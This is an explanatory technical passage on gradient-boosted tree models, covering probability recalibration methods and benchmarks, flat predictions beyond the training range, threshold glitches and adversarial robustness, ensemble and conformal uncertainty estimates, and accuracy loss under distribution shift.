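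CatBoost is therefore the safest of the three without tuning, though its default probabilities still need checking. XGBoost's defaults are a poor choice when the probabilities matter, but a low learning rate and early stopping on log-loss can bring it close to calibration. LightGBM's default results lie between the two, and there is less evidence on tuned LightGBM. None of these studies compared the same library's calibration with and without tuning on the same tables, so it is unclear how much of XGBoost's improvement came from the settings and how much from differences in the data.

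## Does recalibrating the probabilities help?

Recalibration usually helps boosted trees whose probabilities are poor, such as those of XGBoost with default settings. It does little for a model that is already well calibrated, and can make it slightly worse. Recalibration does not change the trees. The user compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes on cases it did not train on, and fits a formula that turns each predicted probability into a corrected one. The user then applies the formula to every later prediction.

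### Which rows to use

The recalibration formula has to be fitted on rows the trees were not trained on. The trees' predictions on their own training rows are too close to the actual outcomes for overconfidence to show.

The simplest way to get data for fitting the correction is to set aside some rows, perhaps a fifth, but that leaves fewer for training the trees. Five-fold cross-validation avoids this problem because every row gets a prediction from a model trained without it, so all the rows can be used to fit the correction. Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018) collected their predictions this way in *Probability Calibration Trees*. For new cases, the user can average the five models' predictions or train a final model on all the rows.

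The usual correction treats all cases with the same predicted probability alike. Suppose a model gives two equally large groups of borrowers a default risk of 0.2, but 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other default. The prediction is right on average, so no such correction can improve it. Leathart and colleagues therefore grew a small decision tree on the original features and fitted a separate correction in each leaf. On 32 public datasets, this gave a lower squared error on average than a single correction for all cases, but it adds another model that can overfit.

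### Platt scaling and beta calibration

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities. For a model that does predict probabilities, the best form works on log-odds:

corrected p = σ(α · ln(p/(1 − p)) + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The user chooses α and β to minimize log-loss on the held-out rows. An α below 1 pulls every prediction towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and β moves all the predictions up or down.

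Suppose there are 200 held-out cases. The model gave 100 of them a probability of 0.95, and 80 of these were positive. It gave the other 100 a probability of 0.2, and 30 were positive. On the log-odds scale, the predictions are 2.94 and −1.39, and the observed frequencies are 1.39 and −0.85. With only two distinct predictions, the best line passes through both points:

α = (1.39 + 0.85) / (2.94 + 1.39) = 0.52 and β = 1.39 − 0.52 × 2.94 = −0.13 (before rounding)

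The correction turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.2 into 0.30. For a new case with a prediction of 0.99, it lowers the log-odds from 4.60 to 2.24, which gives a probability of 0.90. Average log-loss on the held-out cases falls from 0.640 to 0.556.

If the scores separate the classes perfectly in a small held-out set, α grows without limit. Platt avoided this by replacing the outcomes 1 and 0 with the slightly less extreme targets (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With eight positives, for example, the target for a positive case is 0.9.

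Some software, including scikit-learn, fits the curve to the probability itself, as σ(αp + β). This version changes a model's predictions even when they are already well calibrated. For example, if α and β are chosen to keep 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 unchanged, a prediction of 0.75 becomes 0.91.

Beta calibration has three parameters:

corrected p = σ(a · ln p − b · ln(1 − p) + c)

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling on log-odds. If they differ, the correction can adjust high and low probabilities by different amounts. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a prediction of 0.99 falls to 0.91, while 0.01 stays at 0.01. This suits a model that is overconfident only when it predicts the positive class.

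### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never get a lower corrected probability. Among step functions that meet this condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the held-out rows. The algorithm sorts the rows by prediction and goes through their outcomes in order. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two and replaces them with their average, and it keeps pooling backwards until the values no longer decrease.

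| Predicted probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic correction | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

With so few rows, the method overfits. A new case with a prediction of 0.95 gets a probability of exactly 1, and if the outcome is negative, its log-loss is infinite. The flat steps also erase differences in ranking, so predictions of 0.3 and 0.6 get the same probability.

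*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced an alternative because plain isotonic correction sometimes leaves predictions poorly calibrated. For each new case, Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice, once with the new case added as a negative and once with it added as a positive. For the case at 0.95, adding a negative makes the last three outcomes 1, 1 and 0, which pool to p₀ = 0.67. Adding a positive gives p₁ = 1. The usual way to merge the pair is

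p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

which here is 1/1.33 = 0.75, a much more sensible answer than 1. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives a different merging rule, which would give 0.72.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval from p₀ to p₁ is guaranteed to contain a calibrated prediction if the held-out rows and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The calibrated prediction is the one computed with the correct outcome, which is unknown in advance, so the guarantee does not cover the merged number. The interval is also not guaranteed to contain the person's true risk, because even a constant prediction can be calibrated.

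The interval shrinks as the held-out set grows and widens where isotonic regression overfits, as *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a wide interval is a useful warning. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced a faster version of the method that keeps the guarantee.

### XGBoost improves, CatBoost does not

Manokhin and Grønhaug applied five corrections to the 21 classifiers whose uncorrected results appear in the previous section. Venn-Abers prediction lowered log-loss by 14.2 percent on average and beta calibration by 13.7 percent. Beta calibration helped more often, in 67 percent of cases versus 63 percent, but Venn-Abers had fewer very bad results. Platt scaling lowered log-loss by 9.8 percent on average but helped in only half of the cases. Isotonic regression slightly raised log-loss, although it lowered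 the Brier score by 3.7 percent.

These averages include models such as naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbors, whose probabilities are often very poor, so they overstate how much recalibration would help a user of boosted trees. The study also has no significance tests. Platt scaling's poor results may be partly due to the software. Manokhin and Grønhaug cite scikit-learn's code, and their formula applies Platt's curve to the model's score. If the scores were probabilities rather than log-odds, Platt scaling was at a disadvantage.

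*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* has separate results for each boosted-tree library. The table shows the average change after Venn-Abers prediction and the share of test folds that improved.

| Library | Log-loss | Brier score | Average size of Z, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −12.6% (85% of folds) | −5.0% (67%) | 8.70 → 1.26 |
| LightGBM | −6.5% (63%) | −1.5% (43%) | 5.61 → about 1.3 |
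| CatBoost | +2.1% (24%) | +2.2% (18%) | 1.88 → about 1.3 |

Beta calibration did about as well as Venn-Abers, lowering log-loss by 11.2 percent for XGBoost and 7.0 percent for LightGBM. In the paper's direct comparison of the two methods, Venn-Abers lowered it by 10.8 and 6.3 percent, slightly less than in the table above.

After correction, the three libraries were about equally well calibrated, as measured by Spiegelhalter's Z. CatBoost's calibration improved but its log-loss got worse, so it must have lost some of its ability to separate the cases. The correction may be only part of the cause, because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the held-out rows from the training data, which left the corrected models fewer rows to learn from. AUC fell by 0.6 or 0.7 percent for all three libraries. A strictly increasing correction cannot change AUC, so the fall must come from the smaller training set,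 the ties that isotonic steps create, or both. A third run, with fewer training rows and no correction, would separate these causes.

### CalArena: the same model with and without a correction

*CalArena*, published in May 2026, avoids this problem. Berta and colleagues took predictions that earlier benchmarks had stored for validation and test rows, learned each correction from the validation rows and scored it on the test rows, so the underlying model is the same with and without the correction. The benchmark has nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, each using one model on one dataset.

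It measures post-hoc improvement, which is the loss before the correction minus the loss after it, usually for the Brier score. In the Platt example, the improvement in log-loss was 0.640 − 0.556 = 0.084. A correction that uses only the predictions cannot lower the refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration. A correction that blurs useful differences between cases raises the refinement error, which reduces the post-hoc improvement but would not show up in ECE.

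The largest part of the benchmark is the yes-or-no test from the previous section, with 832 experiments on older models. Each method's win rate is the share of the others that it beat. The best correction won about 60 percent of its comparisons, and leaving the probabilities alone won about 50 percent. The average improvements were small:

| Correction | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in log-loss |
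|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling (Platt on log-odds plus a squared term) | 0.0036 | 0.013 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.012 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.011 |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 0.0028 | 0.016 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | −0.162 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.010 |
| A small XGBoost model | 0.0006 | 0.010 |
| Ten bins with equal numbers of cases | −0.0044 | −0.125 |

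Each Brier figure has a margin of error of about 0.004 or more, so none of the gains is clearly different from zero. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score, which limits the penalty for any one case, but its extreme probabilities gave it the worst log-loss of all the methods.

Smooth corrections generally beat those that sort predictions into bins. Dividing the predictions into ten equal groups and giving each group its observed frequency improved ECE by 0.024, more than any other method, but made the Brier score worse. A variant of isotonic regression that joins the centers of the steps with straight lines improved the Brier score by 0.0030, compared with 0.0023 for the standard version.

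In CalArena's results, the names XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost refer to small boosted models that Berta and colleagues used to correct predicted probabilities, with the original probabilities as their only input. A low ranking for "XGBoost" therefore isn't evidence of whether XGBoost's own probabilities need correcting. Small boosted models are too flexible for making these corrections. CatBoost worked better when Berta and colleagues limited its depth to three and required its output to rise with the original prediction.

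Corrections helped more consistently in 314 experiments with newer models, mostly foundation models and neural networks. Spline calibration (which fits a smooth curve), quadratic scaling and beta calibration did best, winning more than 70 percent of their comparisons, while the uncorrected models won less than half.

### Targets with several classes

Recalibration looks more helpful on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. *Beyond IID* reports that recalibrating the saved predictions after tuning and ensembling, on tasks with three or more classes, improved log-loss for nine of the 11 models. Trees gained a lot, and only TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP got worse.

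The correction was structured matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to several classes. It takes the logarithm of each class's probability, multiplies the results by a matrix, adds a shift and converts them back to probabilities. Each corrected probability can therefore depend on all the original ones. With ten classes, the matrix and shift contain 110 numbers to learn, so the method penalizes large values.

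CalArena found the same pattern on problems with more than two classes. In 520 of these experiments with older models, structured matrix scaling won nearly 70 percent of its comparisons, while no correction won less than half. It improved the Brier score by 0.0063, with a margin of error of 0.0039. Matrix scaling without the penalties made log-loss worse by 0.073.

The benchmarks therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Corrections made a clear difference for older models on tasks with several classes and for XGBoost and LightGBM with default settings, but little difference on average for tuned models with yes-or-no outcomes. A model with several classes has more probabilities to get wrong, which may explain part of the contrast. BeyondArena's ablation also counts how many models improved, so a small gain is included if it is consistent. Berta and colleagues do not report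 the yes-or-no gains for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost separately.

### When to recalibrate boosted trees

The first step is to prevent miscalibration by training with a low learning rate, early stopping on log-loss and no class weights. If the model was trained with class weights, the exact formula from the previous section should be applied before any learned correction.

The next step is to measure the calibration slope and intercept on cross-validated predictions. How far the slope must be from 1 to justify recalibrating depends on the number of rows. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half of the cases a probability of 0.88 and the other half 0.12. The measured slope has a standard error of about 0.11 with 200 rows, 0.05 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. With 200 rows, a slope of 0.9 is therefore no reason to recalibrate, but with 10,000 it is strong evidence of overconfidence.

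Recalibrating a model that is already well calibrated adds noise. On real loan data, the calibration slopes of Sudjianto and Burakov's credit models ranged from 0.91 to 1.08 before Platt scaling and from 0.87 to 1.14 after it.

In large samples, fitting k parameters on n rows adds about k/(2n) to log-loss. That is 1/n for Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, and 1.5/n for beta calibration, which fits three. If the model above gave the same predictions but its true slope were 0.9, a perfect correction would lower log-loss by only 0.0023, so Platt scaling would need about 430 rows to offset the error it adds. With a slope of 0.5, a perfect correction would lower log-loss by 0.083, and 100 rows would be enough.

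Recalibration needs more rows when the outcome is rare. If 1 percent of 10,000 cases are positive, the shift β alone has a standard error of about 0.1, and an error of that size changes each predicted risk by roughly 10 percent.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a reasonable rule is:

- **Fewer than about 500 held-out rows:** recalibrate only if the slope or intercept is badly off, and use Platt scaling on log-odds.
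- **Between 500 and several thousand:** use Platt scaling or beta calibration if the error is clearly larger than chance would produce.
- **More than that:** Venn-Abers prediction is also worth trying, if its intervals are narrow. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it more than doubled the processor time for predictions on average, while beta calibration added almost nothing.

The final check needs test rows that were not used to train the trees, choose settings or fit the correction. The user should compare log-loss and the Brier score with and without the correction on these rows, and keep it only if the average improvement per case is clearly larger than its standard error. If some rows were held out of training to fit the correction, the uncorrected model should be trained on those rows too, so that the comparison is fair.

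## What do boosted trees predict for inputs unlike the training data?

Every threshold in a boosted tree lies between two values from the training data. If a feature's value is beyond its outermost threshold, the case reaches the same leaf in every tree as it would with the most extreme training value in that direction, so it gets the same prediction however far out the value is.

### A flat line beyond the data

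Suppose a model is trained on 11 rows where y = 2x, one for each whole number x from 0 to 10. After enough rounds it fits these rows almost exactly, and its highest threshold is 9.5. Every x above 9.5 gets a prediction of about 20. At x = 15 the true value is 30, so the prediction is 10 too low, and at x = 100 it is 180 too low. If every leaf had to hold at least two rows, the highest threshold would be 8.5 and the model would predict about 19 for every x above it.

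The same problem occurs with dates. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-disk failures, notes that its tree models treat any future year like the last training years. They treat a disk model absent from training as a missing value, so they don't distinguish between new disk models.

This helps when an extreme value is an error. The earlier typing error, 9,500 m² instead of 95 for flat 5, would also be harmless in a new input. The two-tree model would still predict €1,170 a month, while a straight line fitted to the five flats' areas would predict about €98,000.

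*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tested models that estimate one quantity from other sensors' readings while some of the sensors fail. XGBoost had the best average rank for accuracy on the corrupted inputs, 2.3, and CatBoost came second with 2.6. The network that was most accurate on clean data lost the most accuracy when the inputs were corrupted. Three training methods made a transformer more resistant to corruption, but all of them increased its error on clean data. The benchmark did not test whether the trees' flat predictions explain their success.

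Clipping extreme inputs to the training range doesn't change a tree's predictions, because trees already treat a value outside that range like the nearest value inside it. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) clipped its test features because one unusually busy day exceeded the training range, but XGBoost would have made the same predictions without the clipping.

### How much it costs when the range is real

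*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 school maths problems into tables with exact, noise-free answers. For each problem, the models trained on 102 rows and predicted the 26 rows with the largest answers. About 96 percent of these answers were larger than any in the training rows. The table shows the median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average of the test answers, and negative for anything worse than that.

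| Method | Median R² on the largest answers |
|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | 0.99 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.76 |
| Straight-line regression | −0.76 |
| TabPFN v2 | −1.34 |
| Always the largest training answer | −1.67 |
| LightGBM | −3.35 |
| XGBoost | −4.06 |
| CatBoost | −5.22 |

All three boosted-tree libraries did worse than a baseline that always predicted the largest answer in the training data. Training on 16 times as many rows barely raised their share of exactly correct answers, which stayed at 0.5 percent or less. In most test rows, each main input was within its training range, but the combination produced an unusually large answer. Trees can therefore fail on target values outside the training range even when no single feature looks extreme.

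*From Tables to Time* (2025) found that TabPFN v2, a pretrained network, also fails to continue trends, because in pretraining its test rows came from the same range as its training rows. TabPFN v2.5 did much better in Cheng and colleagues' test.

Boosted trees can predict above the largest training target because they add up corrections. Cheng and colleagues' claim that tree ensembles cannot do this holds for random forests, which average training values. Suppose the training data contain a small outer flat at €500, a large outer one at €800 and a small central one at €700. Boosted one-split trees learn separate effects of +€300 for size and +€200 for the centre, so they predict €1,000 for a large central flat. That prediction is accurate only if the two effects really add up.

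### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to predict changes instead of levels. If x is time in the first example, y rises by 2 at every step, and 2 is well within the training range. Starting from the last known value of 20, five steps give the correct 30 at x = 15. However, errors accumulate, so a model that predicts a change of 1.9 is off by 0.5 after five steps. Noise also increases, because the difference between two values with independent noise has twice the noise variance of either value. A corrupted last value also carries over into the forecast, so the method loses some of the trees' protection against bad data.

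Another option is to fit a linear model first, to capture the trend, and then train the trees on its errors. Goulet Coulombe (2026) points out in *LGB+* that the linear model fits as much of the pattern as it can before any tree is trained. His alternative fits a small tree and a one-feature linear correction in each round, compares them on rows left out of that round, and keeps the better one.

He tested it on quarterly forecasts of the US economy. From 2007 to 2019, its typical error for unemployment one quarter ahead was 33 percent lower than that of a benchmark that used only past unemployment, mostly because of the linear part. After 2021 the linear part made several forecasts worse, because variables such as materials production wrongly signaled a recession. A linear term extends a relationship beyond the range of the training data even if the relationship no longer holds there.

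Linear leaves build the trend into the trees by giving each leaf a small linear formula instead of one number. This takes more computation, which *Gradient Boosting With Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (2018) reduced by limiting how many features each formula could use. Each leaf's slope is also fitted to few rows, so noise can distort it. If a leaf predicts 20 at x = 10 but noise makes its slope between x = 9 and x = 10 equal 3 instead of 2, it predicts 35 instead of 30 at x = 15. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) limits such errors by truncating the predictions, but a truncated model may again fail to follow a real trend.

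### Jumps at the thresholds

Within the training range, a tiny change in a feature can move the prediction a lot. The two-tree rent model predicts €250 more for a flat of 70.1 m² than for one of 69.9 m². The training data contain no flats between 60 and 80 m², so they don't show where in that gap rents jump, or whether they jump at all. With hundreds of trees the jumps are usually smaller, but they can add up where many trees have thresholds close together.

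In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for glitches, places where the prediction jumps and then jumps back as one feature rises slightly. Their example is a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found glitches in almost every model they examined. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the predicted risk dropped sharply and rose again within a tiny range of one cell-shape measurement, and three cancer specialists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

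Their search covers all possible inputs, so some glitches may involve combinations of values that no real patient has. Chandra and colleagues proved that finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, though their software handled most models of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half. A monotonic constraint rules out glitches in the feature it applies to.

An attacker can look for thresholds on purpose, for example by changing a fraudulent payment just enough to get it approved. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that tree models are vulnerable to small changes of this kind and introduced a more robust way to score splits during training. A small change can move a row near a threshold to the other side, so the method scores each split by its approximate worst case. It doesn't compute the exact worst case because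 even 20 such rows can be arranged in more than a million ways. The method substantially improved robustness, including for XGBoost.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) went further and trained boosted trees with a guaranteed upper limit on the loss an attacker could cause. Making trees robust usually reduces their accuracy somewhat on unaltered data. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact robust training still takes too much computation for boosted trees, so the available methods are approximations. The trees' good results with failing sensors are consistent with this, because a broken sensor's readings are not chosen to cause the most harm.

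### Noise and lack of data

A single boosted model's prediction does not show whether the input is unlike the training data. In the first example, the model returns 20 for x = 10, x = 15 and x = 1,000. A classifier likewise gives a case far from the training data the same probability as the training cases at the edge of that data, and that probability can be close to 0 or 1.

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Data uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, as in a coin toss, and more rows would not remove it. Knowledge uncertainty comes from having few or no training rows like the new case. A predicted probability of 0.5 could reflect either.

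Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty by training several boosted models and measuring how much they disagree. For yes-or-no targets they use entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, data uncertainty is the average of their separate entropies, and knowledge uncertainty is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty.

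| Predictions of the models | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

For numerical targets, each model predicts a mean and a variance. Data uncertainty is the average of the variances, and knowledge uncertainty is the variance of the means. If two models predict rents of €900 and €1,100, each with a standard deviation of €100, both uncertainties are 10,000, and their sum gives a total standard deviation of about €141.

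The models have to differ for this to work. One way to do this is to train ten models with row subsampling and different random seeds. Another is to add random noise to the gradients and shrink the model slightly in every round. With suitable settings and enough rounds, the second method's chance of producing a given model is roughly proportional to how plausible that model is, given the data and a prior assumption.

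Training ten models takes ten times the computation of training one, so Malinin and colleagues also build a "virtual ensemble" from a single model. They train 1,000 trees and treat the first 550, the first 600 and so on up to all 1,000 as ten separate models. Their predictions are partial sums that the full model computes anyway, so they need no extra computation. But any two of these models share at least 550 trees, so they agree too much.

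### How well the ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs

In an artificial table with two categorical features, the training rows covered only some combinations of values. Disagreement between ten models identified the missing combinations perfectly. On real tables, Malinin and colleagues mixed ordinary test rows with rows from an unrelated dataset, rescaled to match. They measured how well uncertainty separated the two by AUC, the chance that an unfamiliar row gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one, averaged over the datasets.

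| Measure | 8 yes-or-no datasets | 10 datasets with numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| One model, total uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Ten models, knowledge uncertainty | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Virtual ensemble, knowledge uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Ten separate models were clearly better than one at detecting inputs unlike the training data. The virtual ensemble was useful for the yes-or-no datasets but worse than a single model for numerical targets. Malinin and colleagues think the categorical features in the yes-or-no datasets made the virtual ensemble's members more varied. Total uncertainty worked best for finding ordinary mistakes, and ten models were no better than one at finding them.

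Rows from an unrelated dataset are an easy test because they differ from the training data much more than, for example, customers from a new country would. An ensemble can flag new combinations of familiar values, but it can miss a single value that is far too large because its predictions are flat beyond the training range. In the y = 2x example, each of the ten models predicts the same value for x = 15 as for x = 10, so their disagreement is the same at both points, and it is small if they all fit the last row well. Comparing each feature with its training range takes very little computation and catches values that are far too large.

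Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues argue in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) that success at detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that an uncertainty estimate is correct. They tested 17 methods on 13 tables with real features and artificial targets, for which they could calculate the right answer. Most of the methods measured the spread of plausible predictions and missed the model's systematic errors. The ten models that all predict 20 at x = 15 have this kind of error.

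### Predicting a whole distribution

A standard boosted model for a numerical target returns one number. Duan, Avati and colleagues (2019), in *NGBoost*, made boosting predict a distribution instead. The user chooses a shape, often the normal distribution, and in each round the method updates its parameters, here the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The loss for a row is

ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

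plus a constant. The slope with respect to μ is −(y − μ)/σ², which makes ordinary gradient boosting unstable. A row with an error of 10 asks for a step of 10 if σ is 1 but only 0.001 if σ is 100. NGBoost uses the natural gradient, which takes into account how much a step changes the distribution. For μ this means multiplying by σ², so the step is 10 in both cases.

NGBoost assumes the chosen distribution shape is right, and it measures only noise. *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) checked NGBoost's 90 percent intervals on 11 datasets. The share of true values inside the intervals ranged from 83 percent on a small table of red wines to 95 percent on a table of 54,007 wave-energy simulations. After a correction learned from held-out rows, the share was between 89.9 and 90.3 percent on every dataset.

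### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction can make such corrections for any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, holds some rows out of training and records how far off the model is on each. With 99 held-out rows and a target of 90 percent, it takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that is €120, a predicted rent of €900 becomes an interval from €780 to €1,020.

If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out rows, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore exceeds the 90th smallest of the other 99 at most 10 percent of the time. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the noise or the quality of the model, though a bad model produces wide intervals. Like Venn-Abers prediction, it requires the held-out rows and the new case to be exchangeable.

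The guarantee holds on average over all cases. In Santos and colleagues' tests, the basic method covered about 90 percent of the true values on all 11 datasets. But on a dataset of medical spending, it covered only 66 percent in the worst slice they found containing at least a fifth of the test rows. Every patient's interval had the same width, even though some patients' spending is much harder to predict.

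Several methods adapt the width of the prediction interval to each case. Conformalized quantile regression trains models for, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles and uses held-out rows to adjust both limits. LoBoost groups cases that reach the same leaves in the first trees and calculates a separate error limit for each group. This raised coverage in the worst slice of the medical data to 83 percent. LoBoost beat the basic method on seven of the 11 datasets on a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalizes misses, but some other adaptive methods often did better than LoBoost.

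For classification, the method returns a set of classes that should contain the true one 90 percent of the time. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, compared such sets on 112 datasets. They grouped cases by the size of the set, measured how often the sets in each group contained the true class, and scored each model by its worst group. Boosted trees scored 0.53 to 0.54 and foundation models 0.49 to 0.52, although the foundation models had a higher AUC (about 0.88, compared with 0.86). On 20 very noisy artificial datasets, boosted trees scored 0.84 and foundation models 0.61.

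The paper concludes that trees give more trustworthy uncertainty estimates, but its score may penalize accurate models. A model that is right 97 percent of the time can get down to 90 percent coverage only by returning an empty set for some cases, since an empty set never contains the true class. The paper's formula for the score does not exclude empty sets. This penalty could also help explain why k-nearest neighbors, which had the lowest AUC, had the best score.

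### When the held-out rows are out of date

In the y = 2x example, a conformal interval based on held-out rows with x between 0 and 10 would be narrow. At x = 15 it might run from 19.5 to 20.5, while the true value is 30. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply there because x = 15 doesn't come from the same distribution as the held-out rows.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured how badly prediction sets can fail when the data change. Lee trained LightGBM models on eight supply-chain tasks with data up to January 2020, used data from February to July 2020 to set the size of the prediction sets for 90 percent coverage, and tested them on later data. The table shows five of the tasks, with the share of each model's total SHAP values that came from its most important feature.

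| Task | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, later | Share of the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Delivery terms of an order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |

The models that failed worst relied heavily on one feature whose values had changed. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied on the sales document number, and almost none of the later numbers had occurred in training. If these numbers rise over time, every new order falls beyond the trees' last threshold for that feature. The sales-office model also relied largely on one feature, but another important feature had stayed fairly stable. Standard tests for changes in the data flagged all eight tasks, so they could not show which models would fail.

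Lee suggests treating a model as at risk if one feature accounts for more than 40 percent of the SHAP total, but this threshold comes from only eight tasks. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the rank correlation between this share and the loss of coverage was 0.85.

Some conformal methods are designed for data that change, but each has a drawback. Some give more weight to the held-out rows that most resemble the new cases. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) points out that this requires knowing how the data have shifted, which is rarely possible for a time series. Another method, adaptive conformal inference, enlarges the prediction sets after each miss and shrinks them after each success. It raised coverage on the sales-group task by 72 percentage points, but the sets then contained roughly 340 to 410 of the 459 possible groups.

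## How much accuracy do they lose when the data change?

Models are often used on data that differ from their training data, such as patients at another hospital or orders placed a year later. Researchers call this distribution shift. On 15 benchmark tasks, chosen because the shift hurt performance, the accuracy of tuned boosted trees fell by 1 to 34 percentage points.

The shift gap is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus its accuracy on unseen data from the training distribution, so a loss is a negative number. If model A falls from 85 to 80 percent and model B from 78 to 77, B loses less, but A is still the better choice on the shifted data. So knowing whether trees lose less accuracy than other models isn't enough to tell which is more accurate after the shift.

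### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a lender predicts default only from whether the applicant has missed payments before. A quarter of its borrowers have missed payments, and 20 percent of them default, compared with 4 percent of the rest.

| | Borrowers with missed payments | Default rate, missed payments | Default rate, none missed | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
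| Covariate shift | 50% | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Label shift | 28% | 35% | 8% | 16% |
| Concept shift | 25% | 20% | 12% | 14% |

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Here the lender has started advertising to people with worse credit records, who default at the same rate as people with similar records did before.

Label shift changes how common each outcome is, but the cases with a given outcome look the same as before. In the example, defaults double, but 62.5 percent of defaulters still have missed payments. The odds of default then rise by the same factor, about 2.2, for every borrower.

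Concept shift is a change in how the features relate to the outcome. For example, people with clean credit records might default three times as often after a large local employer closes.

No group's risk is above 50 percent, so a model that picks the more likely outcome always predicts repayment. Its accuracy falls from 92 percent to 88 with covariate shift, 84 with label shift and 86 with concept shift. After the covariate shift, the model's probabilities are still exactly right, and accuracy falls only because the new borrowers are harder to predict. After the other two shifts, the probabilities are wrong, and more training rows from the old source would not correct them.

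The overall default rate also rises in all three cases, so a change in how often an outcome occurs is not enough to identify which kind of shift caused it.

### Why concept shift is common in tables

A table leaves out most of what affects the outcome. Suppose the lender doesn't record whether a borrower's job is secure. Half of the borrowers with insecure jobs have missed payments, and 40 percent of those who have missed payments default, compared with 10 percent of those who haven't. Among borrowers with secure jobs, a fifth have missed payments, and 10 percent of those default, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The lender then expands from a region where 20 percent of jobs are insecure to one where 60 percent are.

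| What the lender sees | Old region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with missed payments | 26% | 38% |
| Default rate, missed payments | 22% | 34% |
| Default rate, none missed | 3% | 6% |
| Overall default rate | 8% | 16% |

Nothing has changed for a borrower with a given job and payment record, but the lender sees all three kinds of shift at once because the table has no column for job security. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute this pattern to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the outcome.

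Their analysis also explains why, in an earlier study of 16 tabular datasets, models that used every available column did better, both before and after a shift, than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome. A column that is not a cause can still stand in for a hidden variable, as an employer's industry might for job security. The column helps only as long as its relationship to the hidden variable stays the same.

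Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained XGBoost on US census data from 20,000 people in California to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7 percent in California and 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico. The errors that came from concept shift were concentrated among college graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, but the dataset had no column for language. Adding English proficiency from the census cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

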